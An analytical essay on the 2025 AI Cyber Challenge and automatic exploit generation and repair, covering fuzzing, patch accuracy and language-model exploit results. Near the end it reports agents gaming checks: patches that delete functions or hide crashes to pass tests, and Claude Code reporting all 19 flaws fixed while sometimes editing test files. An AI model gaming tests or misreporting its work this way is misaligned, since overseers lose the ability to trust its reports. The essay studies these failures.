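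Counts of real flaws, the ones nobody had planted, also differ. At the ceremony DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, of which the systems had patched 11. One of the 18 was no longer strictly a zero-day, because the program's maintainers had found and fixed it themselves before the announcement. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Their figure is probably more complete, since more information was still to come, according to the ceremony slides. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste of OSTIF, a nonprofit that handled the reports to maintainers, writes that engineers reproduced all 27 candidate flaws but that some did not count as security problems under the projects' own rules.

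### What $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152 and compared it with the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA counted a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle as a successful task.

The official average of $152 per success is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, enough for about 2,360 successes at that price. But Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, right and wrong, excluding duplicates. Even if all 590 had been right, each would have cost more than $600. The official average probably includes duplicates, which were common. Lacrosse's system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw.

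A cost per flaw is easier to interpret. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system found 28 flaws and repaired 19 for $39,600, or about $1,400 per flaw found and $2,100 per flaw repaired. These figures are still low compared with the cost of a specialist's time, but they exclude the cost of building the system. The organizers had also planted most of the flaws, whereas a reward program pays for flaws that nobody knew about.

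Trail of Bits also argues that language models were worth the money, because the top two teams spent the most on them. Ranking the teams by model spending does give almost the same order as ranking them by score. But a system that breaks down stops both spending money and earning points, so some of this pattern would appear even if the models had contributed nothing.

### What language models added to fuzzing

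At the start, many competitors doubted that language models would be much use. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, said in the podcast that they had expected traditional program analysis to win.

To find out what the models contributed, Zhang and colleagues tested which of the planted flaws an ordinary fuzzer could find without them. They ran the fuzzer three times on each program that had a planted flaw, using 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours per run, and counted a flaw as findable if any run found it. They then compared the results with what the seven systems had found during the contest.

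| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Plain fuzzing could find | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the competing systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Fuzzing could find three quarters of the flaws in the C programs but only about a sixth of those in the Java programs. The Java programs tended to need inputs with a strict structure, such as a valid spreadsheet, which random changes usually break. Many of the Java flaws also made a program run forever or use up its memory instead of crashing, and fuzzers handle such failures badly. The sample inputs supplied with the Java projects were also worse than those supplied with the C projects.

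The systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of them, so the result did not depend on one exceptional team. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that supplied a recent change to the code. A fuzzer cannot interpret the change, but a language model can read it, identify a suspicious line and work out which input would reach it. Two teams had built fuzzers that calculate how to steer toward changed code, which is the traditional way to use such a hint. These fuzzers found no flaws of this kind that the other systems had missed.

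In other cases, models helped by producing input that the program would accept. They read the source code, worked out the input format and wrote a short program to generate matching files. They could also handle conditions that give a fuzzer no feedback on whether it is getting closer, such as when a program first decompresses its input or checks it against a complicated text pattern.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to language models because models were the main thing the teams had added to fuzzing. Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain built their search mostly from basic fuzzing and language models, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. The researchers did not test this attribution directly by rerunning the competing systems without the models. A longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more than 34 flaws, so the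 number that needed something beyond fuzzing may be lower than 29.

The scores by language support the same conclusion. 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing, spent $1,100 on models and used them mainly to write starting inputs. It earned 49.1 points for proofs in C, just behind Team Atlanta's 52.6, but four other teams beat it in Java. All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain spent 11 times as much on models and scored higher in Java (29.7 points) than in C (22.6).

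Both approaches missed seven flaws. Two were in curl, where an input had to pass through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling before it reached the faulty code. Language models made small errors at each step, and a single error spoiled the input. The other five were in Java code, mostly in one harness for a PDF library. An easily reached flaw there made the program hang repeatedly, which kept the fuzzer from reaching the flaws behind it.

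### How hard the planted flaws were

The discovery rate of 86 percent depends on the difficulty of the flaws, and the organizers did not try to make all of them hard to find. In their notes on Wireshark and two other C projects, they wrote that they meant those challenges to test repairs and the sorting of duplicates. Plain fuzzing could find most of the flaws in those challenges.

Stenberg, who maintains curl, looked up the six flaws planted in it and described them in *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025). Three were nearly the same mistake, each in the code for a made-up network protocol. He found all six rather straightforward, suspected that many tools could already find them, and suggested that future contests needed harder ones. He thought the real obstacle was probably the large number of other possible problems that such tools report.

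Yet for two of those six flaws, no system produced a proof. Stenberg was probably judging how easy the faulty lines were to notice, while the contest required an input that reached them. A reader can see that a line is wrong without knowing how to encrypt a message so that the program reaches it. Stenberg had not looked closely at the other projects and acknowledged that their flaws might have been harder.

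### Why capable systems stopped

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap in scores. The organizers released the challenges in seven batches. Trail of Bits and Theori kept up with the leaders early on, but Trail of Bits earned few points after the third batch, and Theori earned few after the fourth. Lacrosse, whose central machine ran out of memory, was mostly inactive after the early batches.

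The most likely cause of the first two failures was a Wireshark challenge in the third batch. Wireshark has 47 harnesses, and each took about 21 gigabytes once built, so the challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that did not manage its disks carefully could fill them and crash. Theori's system also appears to have kept working on challenges from the first batch after they had closed, which would have made the shortage worse. These explanations are partly guesswork, since the teams chose which records to send to the organizers.

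The systems that kept running also had faults. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Shellphish had set its language model budget incorrectly. Even the winning system failed on every challenge from one Java project, Apache POI, but it reported no problem and kept signaling that it was running.

Smaller mismatches also lost teams points. One flaw in a video decoder showed up only with a particular kind of error detector, and although several teams had installed that detector, only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly. Another program had five separate flaws in one long function, and some systems discarded four of them as duplicates of the first. By subtraction, two of the 34 flaws that plain fuzzing could find were missed by all seven systems.

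Team Atlanta made reliability its first priority. It built several search systems that used different methods and shared as little as possible, so that if one failed the others would keep running. One system cautiously left the programs' build process alone, while another altered the programs heavily to search them better. Team Atlanta accepted the extra computing this duplication required, and used 87 percent of its computing allowance, more than any other team.

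A few hours before the submission deadline, the team noticed that its system would not repair any file with "fuzz" in its path. This rule was meant to keep the system from patching the test harnesses, but the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the projects the team was testing on. If they had done the same in the final, the system might have written no patches. The team fixed the rule in time and later learned that none of the projects in the final had such a name.

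The researchers estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have placed in the top three. They base this on the fuzzing experiment and on their trial of two standard repair agents, the simpler of which correctly fixed 31 of the 63 flaws. At full value, 34 proofs and 31 patches would score 254 points before any bundles, and Theori took third place with 210.7. The estimate is plausible but generous, because the repair agent received a working proof for every flaw, including those the fuzzer could not have found, and neither technique had to handle dozens of challenges at once. Third place was also easier to reach partly because two of the three leading systems had stopped running. If they had continued, the same techniques might have finished fourth or fifth.

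### How much skill the outages hide

Breakdowns affected the results of the two contests differently. In 2016 Mayhem could win while idle, because an untouched program kept earning points. In 2025 an idle system earned nothing, so each hour of downtime lowered the score and made the system look less capable than it was. Carney said in the podcast that the scoreboard accurately reflected performance in the contest, but that "it's not an accurate representation of their potential or even capability today." He had reason to present the teams favorably, but the contest records support him.

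A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one. Team Atlanta could not have earned 171 points for patches without an effective way of writing them, but we can infer almost nothing about the quality of Lacrosse's methods from its 9.6 points. Comparisons between tasks need the same caution. 42-b3yond-6ug earned five times as many points from proofs as from patches, but its submission bug explains much of that difference, so the gap is weak evidence that machines are better at tasks whose results are easier to check.

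The combined figure of 54 flaws is less sensitive to breakdowns because it includes any flaw that at least one of the seven systems found. But it overstates what any one system could do. *PatchIsland*, which describes the winning system's repair component, reports that it repaired 31 of 43 flaws in the final.

Whether to count reliability as part of a system's ability depends on how people would use the system. A company that wanted to leave it alone for a week would need it to keep running when its disk filled up. A person monitoring it could have cleared the disk and restarted it within minutes, so the scores understate what most of these systems could do with occasional human help. But the contest was easier than unattended work in another respect, because people had already written the harnesses and set up each program to build. Zhang and colleagues list automating those jobs among the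 things the contest did not test.

### Follow-up since the final

All seven teams had to publish their systems to collect their prizes, and the systems are now available in AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive*, along with the challenges and the scoring software. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million, up to $200,000 for each team, for using the systems on software used in critical infrastructure. Some teams have since searched other open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Woeste reports that the system built by the team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36.

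Trail of Bits released a version of its system that runs on a laptop, and Team Atlanta has been rebuilding its own to run on a single workstation. The contest versions needed large clusters of rented computers and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, which made them impractical for most maintainers.

The contest also tested the language models of mid-2025, which newer ones have overtaken. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ordinary coding agents, with no special preparation, on the same 63 flaws. The best agents repaired about 45 correctly, compared with 33 for an agent using an older model. Each agent started with a crash and worked on one flaw at a time, so neither weak searching nor a full disk could affect the result. The experiment measured only repair, so it does not show whether newer models would also find more of the flaws.

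## Automatic exploit generation, from hand-written rules to language models

Only the 2016 contest required working exploits, so most evidence on whether machines can use a flaw to take control of a system comes from research on automatic exploit generation outside the contests.

Automatic exploit generation is a good test of the idea that AI advances fastest where a computer can check success, because exploits have always been fairly easy to check. Yet it improved slowly for more than a decade, and then very quickly once researchers began using language models, which suggests that an easy check is not enough by itself.

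### Attacks derived from patches

When a company releases a patch, anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues tested whether a computer could turn that comparison into an attack. Given both versions of a program, their system looked for an input that the new version would reject and the old one would mishandle.

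The system produced an attack for each of the five Microsoft programs it was tested on. Its developers knew of no public exploit for three of the flaws. The fastest attack took less than 30 seconds to generate, while Windows Update needed about a day to deliver a new patch to 80 percent of computers. None of the system's three search methods worked on every program; the best succeeded on four and the worst on two.

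The researchers counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit. Of their five attacks, three at first only crashed the program, one froze the whole computer, and one read files that a web server should have kept private. The security company Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that a working exploit takes many steps and that this system automated only one. That fairly described most of the first attacks, but the researchers eventually took control of all three crashing programs by repeating each attack until it worked.

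The method applied only to flaws that a patch fixes by adding a check on the input. In the library example, it could have used a patch that measures the name before storing it, but not one that makes more room for long names. The automatic test of success was also incomplete, since a computer can check an exploit only after someone has defined what the exploit should achieve. The researchers had no detector for stolen files or a frozen computer, so they confirmed those two attacks by hand.

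### Exploits from the program alone

*AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) presented a system that could generate exploits without a patch. The system, also called AEG, searched a program's source code for flaws and tried to produce an exploit that opened a command line, from which an attacker can run other programs. It then ran the exploit to check that it worked. AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, including two for zero-days. Generating an exploit took just under two minutes on average and 21 minutes at most.

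A year later, the same group at Carnegie Mellon tested Mayhem, the forerunner of the 2016 winner. Mayhem needed only the compiled program. It produced exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows. Two of the exploits used previously unknown vulnerabilities. The slowest exploit took almost four hours to generate.

Both systems often started with information about the input they were looking for:

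| Starting information about the input | AEG (16 exploits) | Mayhem (29 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Its length | 6 | 14 |
| Part of its text | 5 | 5 |
| A complete input | 1 | 10 |

AEG worked out the length automatically, so it produced ten of its 16 exploits without human help. With Mayhem, people supplied the information in every case, and for ten programs they supplied an input that caused a crash. The researchers then gave Mayhem less and less of this input for six programs that needed one. For most of the six, removing a single character could stop Mayhem from finding the flaw in time.

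The systems also worked under easy conditions. Both handled only two kinds of flaw, and neither tried to get past two defenses that were already common. One moves a program's memory to unpredictable addresses, and the other stops a computer from running data as code. The group had a separate tool that could often adapt an exploit to get past both defenses, but did not combine it with Mayhem in these tests.

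These results also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Avgerinos and colleagues took their programs from public lists of known flaws and reported only successes. The group ran a more informative test for *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014), an overview of its research. It used a very simple fuzzer on all 1,168 programs in one directory of Debian, a version of Linux, and found 52 distinct bugs. The researchers checked these by hand and judged that an attacker could use five of them to take control. Mayhem exploited four of the five, each in under half a minute. It missed the fifth because its calculations included one unnecessary condition. Once the researchers removed that condition, Mayhem exploited the bug in less than five seconds.

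Four out of five is better evidence than 29 out of 29, because the researchers tested a whole directory instead of programs with known flaws. But five is a small sample, and such a simple fuzzer finds mostly shallow bugs. When the group extended the search, it found more than 13,000 bugs and showed that just over 150 were exploitable. Mayhem's failure to exploit a bug didn't prove the bug was harmless, so it's unclear how many of the others a skilled person could have exploited. The overview describes the problem as "far from being solved", with large programs such as Internet Explorer still mostly too hard to exploit automatically.

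### Why an easy check was not enough

Researchers had to develop separate methods for different kinds of flaw. AEG exploited overflows on the stack, the part of memory that holds a function's working data while the function runs. Programs keep longer-lived data on the heap, whose arrangement depends on everything the program has done so far. Avgerinos and colleagues expected extending AEG to heap overflows to be straightforward. Seven years later, the security researcher Sean Heelan and his co-authors wrote in *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* (2018) that none of the Cyber Grand Challenge systems appeared to have tackled the particular difficulties of the heap.

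Mechanical Phish also relied on a fixed list of four kinds of crash, which its builders had chosen to suit the flaws they expected in the 2016 contest. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later concluded that automatic exploitation "requires more than the 'bag of techniques' approach we developed."

People also had to describe in precise logical terms how the computer itself behaves. The Carnegie Mellon group spent almost a year correcting errors in its description of one small family of processor instructions.

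The number of possible routes through a program was another obstacle. When Brumley and colleagues included one more function in the search for one of the Microsoft programs, the number of routes rose from 496 to 10,416 and the solver ran out of memory. In their experience, a solver either solved such a problem within a few minutes or could not solve it in any reasonable time.

A pass-or-fail check does little to guide a search that large. In *PhD Thesis*, a post about his doctoral research, Heelan argues that a system that treats exploitation as a single problem gets no useful feedback on whether it is getting closer. The check cannot rank failed attempts, so exploits lack one of the five properties on Wei's list. The slow progress of these years is therefore evidence against the simple claim that progress is fast on checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence against Wei's fuller version.

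Finally, these systems did not learn from their attempts. AEG could produce 3,265 variants of one exploit in an hour, but doing so did not make it better at exploiting the next program. It improved only when people rewrote it. Researchers also had trouble learning from one another's results because, as Brooks points out, they tested their methods on different software and had no common set of programs until DARPA published one. In their survey of the field, *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking?*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2018) predicted that further progress would depend on machine learning.

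### Automating one step at a time

Heelan thought that earlier systems, including all those in the 2016 contest, made a more basic mistake by assuming that a few changes would turn an input that crashes a program into an exploit. In practice, he writes, the crash is usually just the start, and the exploit's writer often discards most of the original input. A real exploit is more like a small program with several stages, and the flaw is one of its parts.

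He and his co-authors therefore automated only one stage, arranging the heap. A person writes the rest of the exploit and marks the gaps, and the computer searches for ways to fill them. They tested this on the software that runs PHP, a common language for websites. They combined three known flaws with ten possible targets in memory to make 30 tasks.

The system solved 21 of the 30 tasks. On average, it found a solution in less than ten minutes, after about 720,000 attempts. It solved all 15 tasks in which the available commands had no unwanted effects on memory, but only six of the 15 in which they had such effects. Eight of the nine failures involved the same flaw, so the success rate could easily have been much higher or lower with a different choice of three flaws.

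Working on one stage also made better feedback possible. A later version of the search scored each attempt by how close it came to the right arrangement, and did far better than random guessing. *MAZE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) produced the desired arrangement in more than 90 percent of its tests, which included software for running PHP, Python and Perl. But these success rates are for only one stage, and an exploit fails if any stage fails.

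Before language models could write useful programs, Heelan expected the field to develop more like his unfinished exploits, in which people and computers fill in different parts, than like systems that do everything.

### From known flaws to a new one

The first well-known results with language models came from tests on flaws that were already public. In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois tested agents on 15 such flaws. An agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of them when given their public descriptions, but only 7 percent without the descriptions. It was therefore much better at exploiting a flaw that someone had described than at finding one.

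CyberGym, a benchmark Berkeley researchers released in 2025, is far larger, with 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and must produce an input that triggers the fault. Such an input is a proof of vulnerability in the 2025 sense, a step short of an exploit. At first the best combination of model and agent software succeeded about 12 percent of the time. The flaws are public, so a model may have seen the patches or reports in training. Many later benchmarks require working exploits.

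*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) describes an experiment that avoided this problem. Heelan gave agents based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The six scenarios combined various modern defenses and restrictions with goals such as opening a command line or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

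This experiment addresses two common objections to exploit research. The flaw was a zero-day, so the models are very unlikely to have seen an exploit for it in training, and Heelan left the defenses on, unlike the Carnegie Mellon group. But he chose the target, and one flaw in one small program cannot show how often the agents would succeed elsewhere. A web browser, for instance, is much larger and has more layers of defense. Heelan published his code, so other researchers can repeat the experiment.

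The systems being checked had changed much more than the success check itself, since AEG also tested whether a command line opened in 2011. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people write exploits, so researchers don't have to supply a rule for every kind of flaw. The models can also write a program in several stages, and their developers may have trained them on attempts that passed automatic checks. Heelan's experiment can't separate these causes, but it suggests that an easy check helps some systems much more than others.

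### The jump in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from CSIS, a Washington research institute. It had also combined several flaws into single attacks.

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's own researchers, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), called the model's exploit development a "step-change" over earlier models. They gave this as one of the main reasons for releasing it only through Project Glasswing, a restricted program. They were most concerned that it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those into a complete attack. Heelan had identified this kind of multi-stage work as the main thing earlier systems could not do.

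These targets were much harder than QuickJS, and the model could not have memorized exploits for the flaws because they were new. But a list of successes, like AEG's table, does not show how often attempts failed. The company that sells the model also chose which results to announce.

An outside review supports part of Anthropic's account. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview reached a score that the earlier trend would have predicted for about seven months later. Epoch AI concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws had really jumped, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

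Epoch AI later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend. Models that anyone could download were still behind. Two groups of evaluators placed one of them, GLM 5.2, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this ability was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster rate. The institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Its tasks cover more than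 exploits, so its figures and Epoch AI's index don't measure quite the same thing.

### Why the gain in finding flaws is less clear

The difference in Epoch AI's review between models' ability to exploit flaws and their ability to find them may partly reflect what researchers can measure. To test exploitation, researchers can choose a flaw they know to be usable and see whether the model takes control. To test finding, they have no list of the serious undiscovered flaws in important software to check the model's results against. They can plant flaws, but these may be easier to find than the ones that remain after years of expert review.

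In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin gave about even odds that people had overstated the model's abilities. In its defense, he argued that the less impressive benchmark results did not cover what had worried people most, the discovery of serious zero-days in key software, and that no good benchmark for this existed. He also noted that steady progress on a graph can still produce a sudden change in practice, for example if a small gain in ability is just enough to defeat a defense that had stopped every earlier model.

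The experience of people who handle bug reports partly fills this gap. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the web security service Let's Encrypt, says that most of the reports open-source projects received from language models in 2025 were poor, but that by 2026 a report was likely to describe a real bug. This suggests that models got better at finding flaws, although ISRG gives no figures and does not single out Mythos Preview.

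ISRG adds that reports from language models still often misjudge how severe a bug is or whether anyone could exploit it. Some of these mistakes may come from people who asked only for a model's opinion of a bug and never had it try to build an exploit. The best models are very good at building exploits, and a working one would prove that the bug is exploitable.

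## Automatic repair and the limits of passing tests

Automatic checks are less complete for repairs than for exploits. A computer can quickly show that a patch is bad, but someone still has to read a patch that passes every test.

One flaw from the 2025 final shows how a plausible patch can differ from a correct one. The flaw was in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain links to other files, and a malicious archive could use them to reach files outside the folder where the library was unpacking it. A correct patch checks where each link leads without altering it. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI agent's patch that instead rewrote the links, turning directions such as "the file next to this one" into a full address on that particular computer. The patched library blocked the attack and passed its tests, but anyone who unpacked an archive and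 later moved the folder would find that its links still pointed to the old location.

### What the 2016 referee caught

Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs in the 2016 final, according to Team Shellphish. It withdrew 22 percent of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it down too much. The team had dropped almost all testing of patches because fewer than 2 percent had failed on practice programs. During the final, the machine checked only that a patched program did not crash when given a few fixed strings, such as the letter B.

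These failures were easier to detect than the one with the archive links because the referee's feedback showed the machine which patches to withdraw. Mechanical Phish's patches were also different in that they added general protections to a program rather than repairing particular flaws.

In the 2015 qualifier, only crashes counted, so a patch could pass the check without repairing anything. Team Shellphish later found that at least one team had replaced every instruction that crashed with an instruction to quit. A program that quits is little more use to its owner than one that crashes, but quitting did not count as a crash, so the team earned points for defense. Shellphish's own tool similarly made the program quit, but only when an instruction was about to use memory that it could not access.

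### Reading the patches that passed

Zhang and colleagues tested two standard repair agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simpler agent that Team Atlanta also used as part of its system. For each flaw, they gave both agents an input that triggered it and the resulting error report. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tried to repair each flaw three times. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that passed the automatic checks.

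| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | 53 of 63 (84%) | 57 of 63 (90%) |
| Of these, failed review | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Flaws with a correct patch | 33 of 63 (52%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |

MultiRetrieval did better than the other agent on the automatic checks but fell slightly behind after review, although a difference of two flaws could easily be chance. The researchers pooled each agent's three runs, so a flaw seems to count as repaired if any run produced a correct patch. Someone who ran an agent once and accepted every patch that passed would probably get a larger share of bad patches than the table suggests.

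Many of the correct patches fixed textbook flaws, such as a missing length check, where the error report pointed directly to the fault. At least three were for planted back doors labeled "flag", which the agent only had to delete.

Some of the bad patches treated the symptom without fixing the cause. When a malformed file sent a program into an endless loop, for example, agents often capped the number of repetitions instead of fixing the loop. The program no longer hung, but the cap could also stop it from fully processing a legitimate file that needed more repetitions.

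Other patches repaired only part of the flaw. In Mongoose, a networking library, agents repaired the source files named in the error reports but missed a combined copy of the source, which the reports did not mention. In a PDF library, an agent tightened the settings for reading one kind of file but left out an important setting.

The researchers name ten flaws for which a patch stopped the crash but changed what the program did, more than for any other kind of error. Two examples are the archive links and the image library that drew the wrong colors. A crash test cannot detect such errors, and a functional test detects them only if it covers the behavior that changed.

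A few patches added new bugs. One removed an instruction that released memory, so the program gradually used up more of it. Another made part of a program's encoding code unreachable. Other mistakes came from not knowing the subject. In Wireshark, some patches relied on the length a packet claims to have instead of the length the program had verified, and a crash report doesn't contain the information needed to choose between them.

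### Accuracy in the final itself

The seven competing systems also submitted bad patches. The table shows the share of each team's submissions that the organizers counted as accurate, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' percentages.

| Team | Accurate proofs | Accurate patches | Patch accuracy | Could patch without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | 100% | No |
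| Team Atlanta | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | 84% | No |
| Trail of Bits | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | 79% | No |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 75% | No |
| Lacrosse | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 33% | Yes |
| Theori | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | 32% | Yes |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | 23% | Yes |

The organizers' measure of accuracy differed slightly from correctness. They credited the smallest set of patches that fixed all the flaws a team had repaired, and counted any redundant patch as inaccurate, so submitting two good patches for one flaw could lower a team's accuracy. Submitting a patch that broke the program did not, because patches that failed the functional tests counted neither for nor against the team. Team Atlanta submitted 42 patches, according to *PatchIsland*, and the organizers confirmed 31. That is 74 percent of its submissions, compared with the 84 percent accuracy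 shown in the table.

Zhang and colleagues urge caution about both ends of the ranking. The bad patches from Theori and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain came mostly in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the systems wrote many patches at once without removing duplicates. Shellphish's perfect record may partly reflect which flaws it happened to repair. It also rests on only 11 patches, and a system that was right 76 percent of the time would still get all 11 right about once in 20 tries.

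The three systems that could write a patch without first triggering the flaw had the three lowest accuracies. The bursts of duplicates explain much of the difference. Having no crash to test such patches against may also have contributed, but all three systems limited how many of them they submitted. Slides from the award ceremony of the contest, known as AIxCC, list three patches written this way among the 11 that repaired real flaws nobody had planted.

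### Judging reports of flaws

The final's other judgment task was to decide which of 13 reported flaws were real; five were not. The systems from 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish gave the most correct verdicts, ten and nine respectively, and both relied mainly on a language model's assessment.

Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain were the three teams that relied mainly on matching crashes. They never called a report false, so each could get at most eight right. All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain gave seven verdicts and Trail of Bits gave one, all correct. Team Atlanta gave eight, but two were wrong because its system had matched crashes to false reports. The crashes were real but were not what the reports described, so the automatic check still required some judgment about whether a crash matched a report.

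Outages affected this task too. Six of the 13 reports arrived in the last two batches of challenges, after Trail of Bits and Theori had mostly stopped. The teams also had little reason to work hard on verdicts, which earned far fewer points than patches.

### Would better tests close the gap?

Perhaps the bad patches reflect poor tests more than any real limit on checking repairs. *PatchIsland* supports this view with the winning team's review of its own patches. The team's system wrote 28 plausible patches for planted flaws, and 27 were correct. It also wrote 14 for flaws that the organizers had not meant to include, and only four of those were correct. The team blames a lack of tests. According to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025), many but not all challenges came with functional tests, and nobody had designed tests around unknown flaws. One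 of the ten bad patches made the program ignore the error and return nothing, which hid the crash and left the flaw in place.

The two groups of flaws may also have differed in other ways, and tests cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues' agents also worked on planted flaws with functional tests, but reviewers rejected 38 and 46 percent of their results, rather than one in 28. The winning system had newer models and chose among its agents more carefully. Its builders had noticed that some agents quickly produced patches that merely deleted a function or made it stop early. The system would often have chosen those patches if it had run all the agents at once and taken the first patch to pass, so the team gave priority to the agents that were more often correct.

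Several teams checked their patches more thoroughly than the basic tests required. Shellphish tried each patch against up to 20 proofs, had a language model judge it, fuzzed the patched program for five minutes and waited at least an hour before submitting. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems tended to use at least one check of this kind. But the two least accurate teams also used such checks. Theori tested its patches against every proof it had, and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain used a model to judge the patches it wrote without a proof. The organizers' check was stronger than any single team's because it used everyone's proofs. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that one team's proof could therefore defeat another team's patch and reduce its accuracy.

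*PatchBench* (2026) shows that better automatic tests catch many more bad patches. The benchmark checks whether a patched program still behaves as it should on harmless inputs, and patches passed these checks 63.4 percent of the time on average. Removing one check, which examines the state of the program's output, raised the share of flaws that agents appeared to solve by 4.7 to 11.3 percentage points. The increase was 9.4 points for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem also affects much newer models than those in the 2025 final. The checks rejected patches at about the same rate as Zhang and colleagues' reviewers, but the two studies used different flaws, and the two methods may not catch the same errors.

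Human reviewers still find errors in patches that have passed a benchmark's checks. *ContraFix* (2026) reports an audit of 184 such patches from one repair system. Only 107, or 58 percent, were correct. Another 44 were incomplete or blocked only the input that came with the flaw, and the remaining 33 apparently damaged the program's normal behavior.

When an agent is given a new test, passing it also becomes one of the agent's goals. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) edits the code until the program builds, no longer crashes on the input that triggered the bug, and passes the project's tests. Because the agent used all its tests to produce the patch, none are left to check the patch independently.

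Agents can also misreport their results. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, asked Claude Code to fix 19 Java flaws from the contest's collection, and it reported that it had fixed them all. The researchers ran the full tests themselves and found three cases where the patched program failed a test or the agent had changed the test files. They counted the other 16 patches as correct because they passed the tests, but a reviewer might have accepted fewer.

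Better tests would therefore narrow the gap, but writing them requires knowing what the program should do. To catch the bad archive patch, for example, a test's author would have to think of checking that links stay as they were. This takes much the same judgment as reviewing the patch, but the author exercises it only once, and the test can then check any number of later patches.

### What 63 flaws and 13 reports can show

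Of the seven systems, all but Shellphish's were less accurate with patches than with proofs. Overall, the organizers counted 84 percent of the proofs as accurate and 49 percent of the patches. Outages probably don't explain this gap, because a system that has stopped running submits nothing. The rules explain part of it, since redundant patches counted against a team but duplicate proofs did not. Repairing a flaw may also be harder than triggering it for reasons unrelated to checking.

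The trial of the two standard agents avoids both problems because it applied two standards to the same patches. The agents met the automatic standard for 84 and 90 percent of the flaws but satisfied the reviewers for only about half. This is good evidence that these agents find it easier to pass the available tests than to write a correct patch, but it gives only a rough estimate of the difference. With 53 flaws, Claude Code's true share of bad patches could plausibly be from 25 to 51 percent. Even that range is too narrow, because the flaws were not independent. Twelve were in Wireshark, and five were the same mistake repeated within one function of another program.

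The 13 reports are much weaker evidence. Ten correct verdicts are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 46 to 95 percent, which includes the 62 percent a system would score by marking every report valid. We cannot tell from the contest whether even the best system had any skill at this task. We also cannot compare its accuracy on reports with its accuracy on patches, because it is much easier to guess a correct verdict than to fix a program with a random change.

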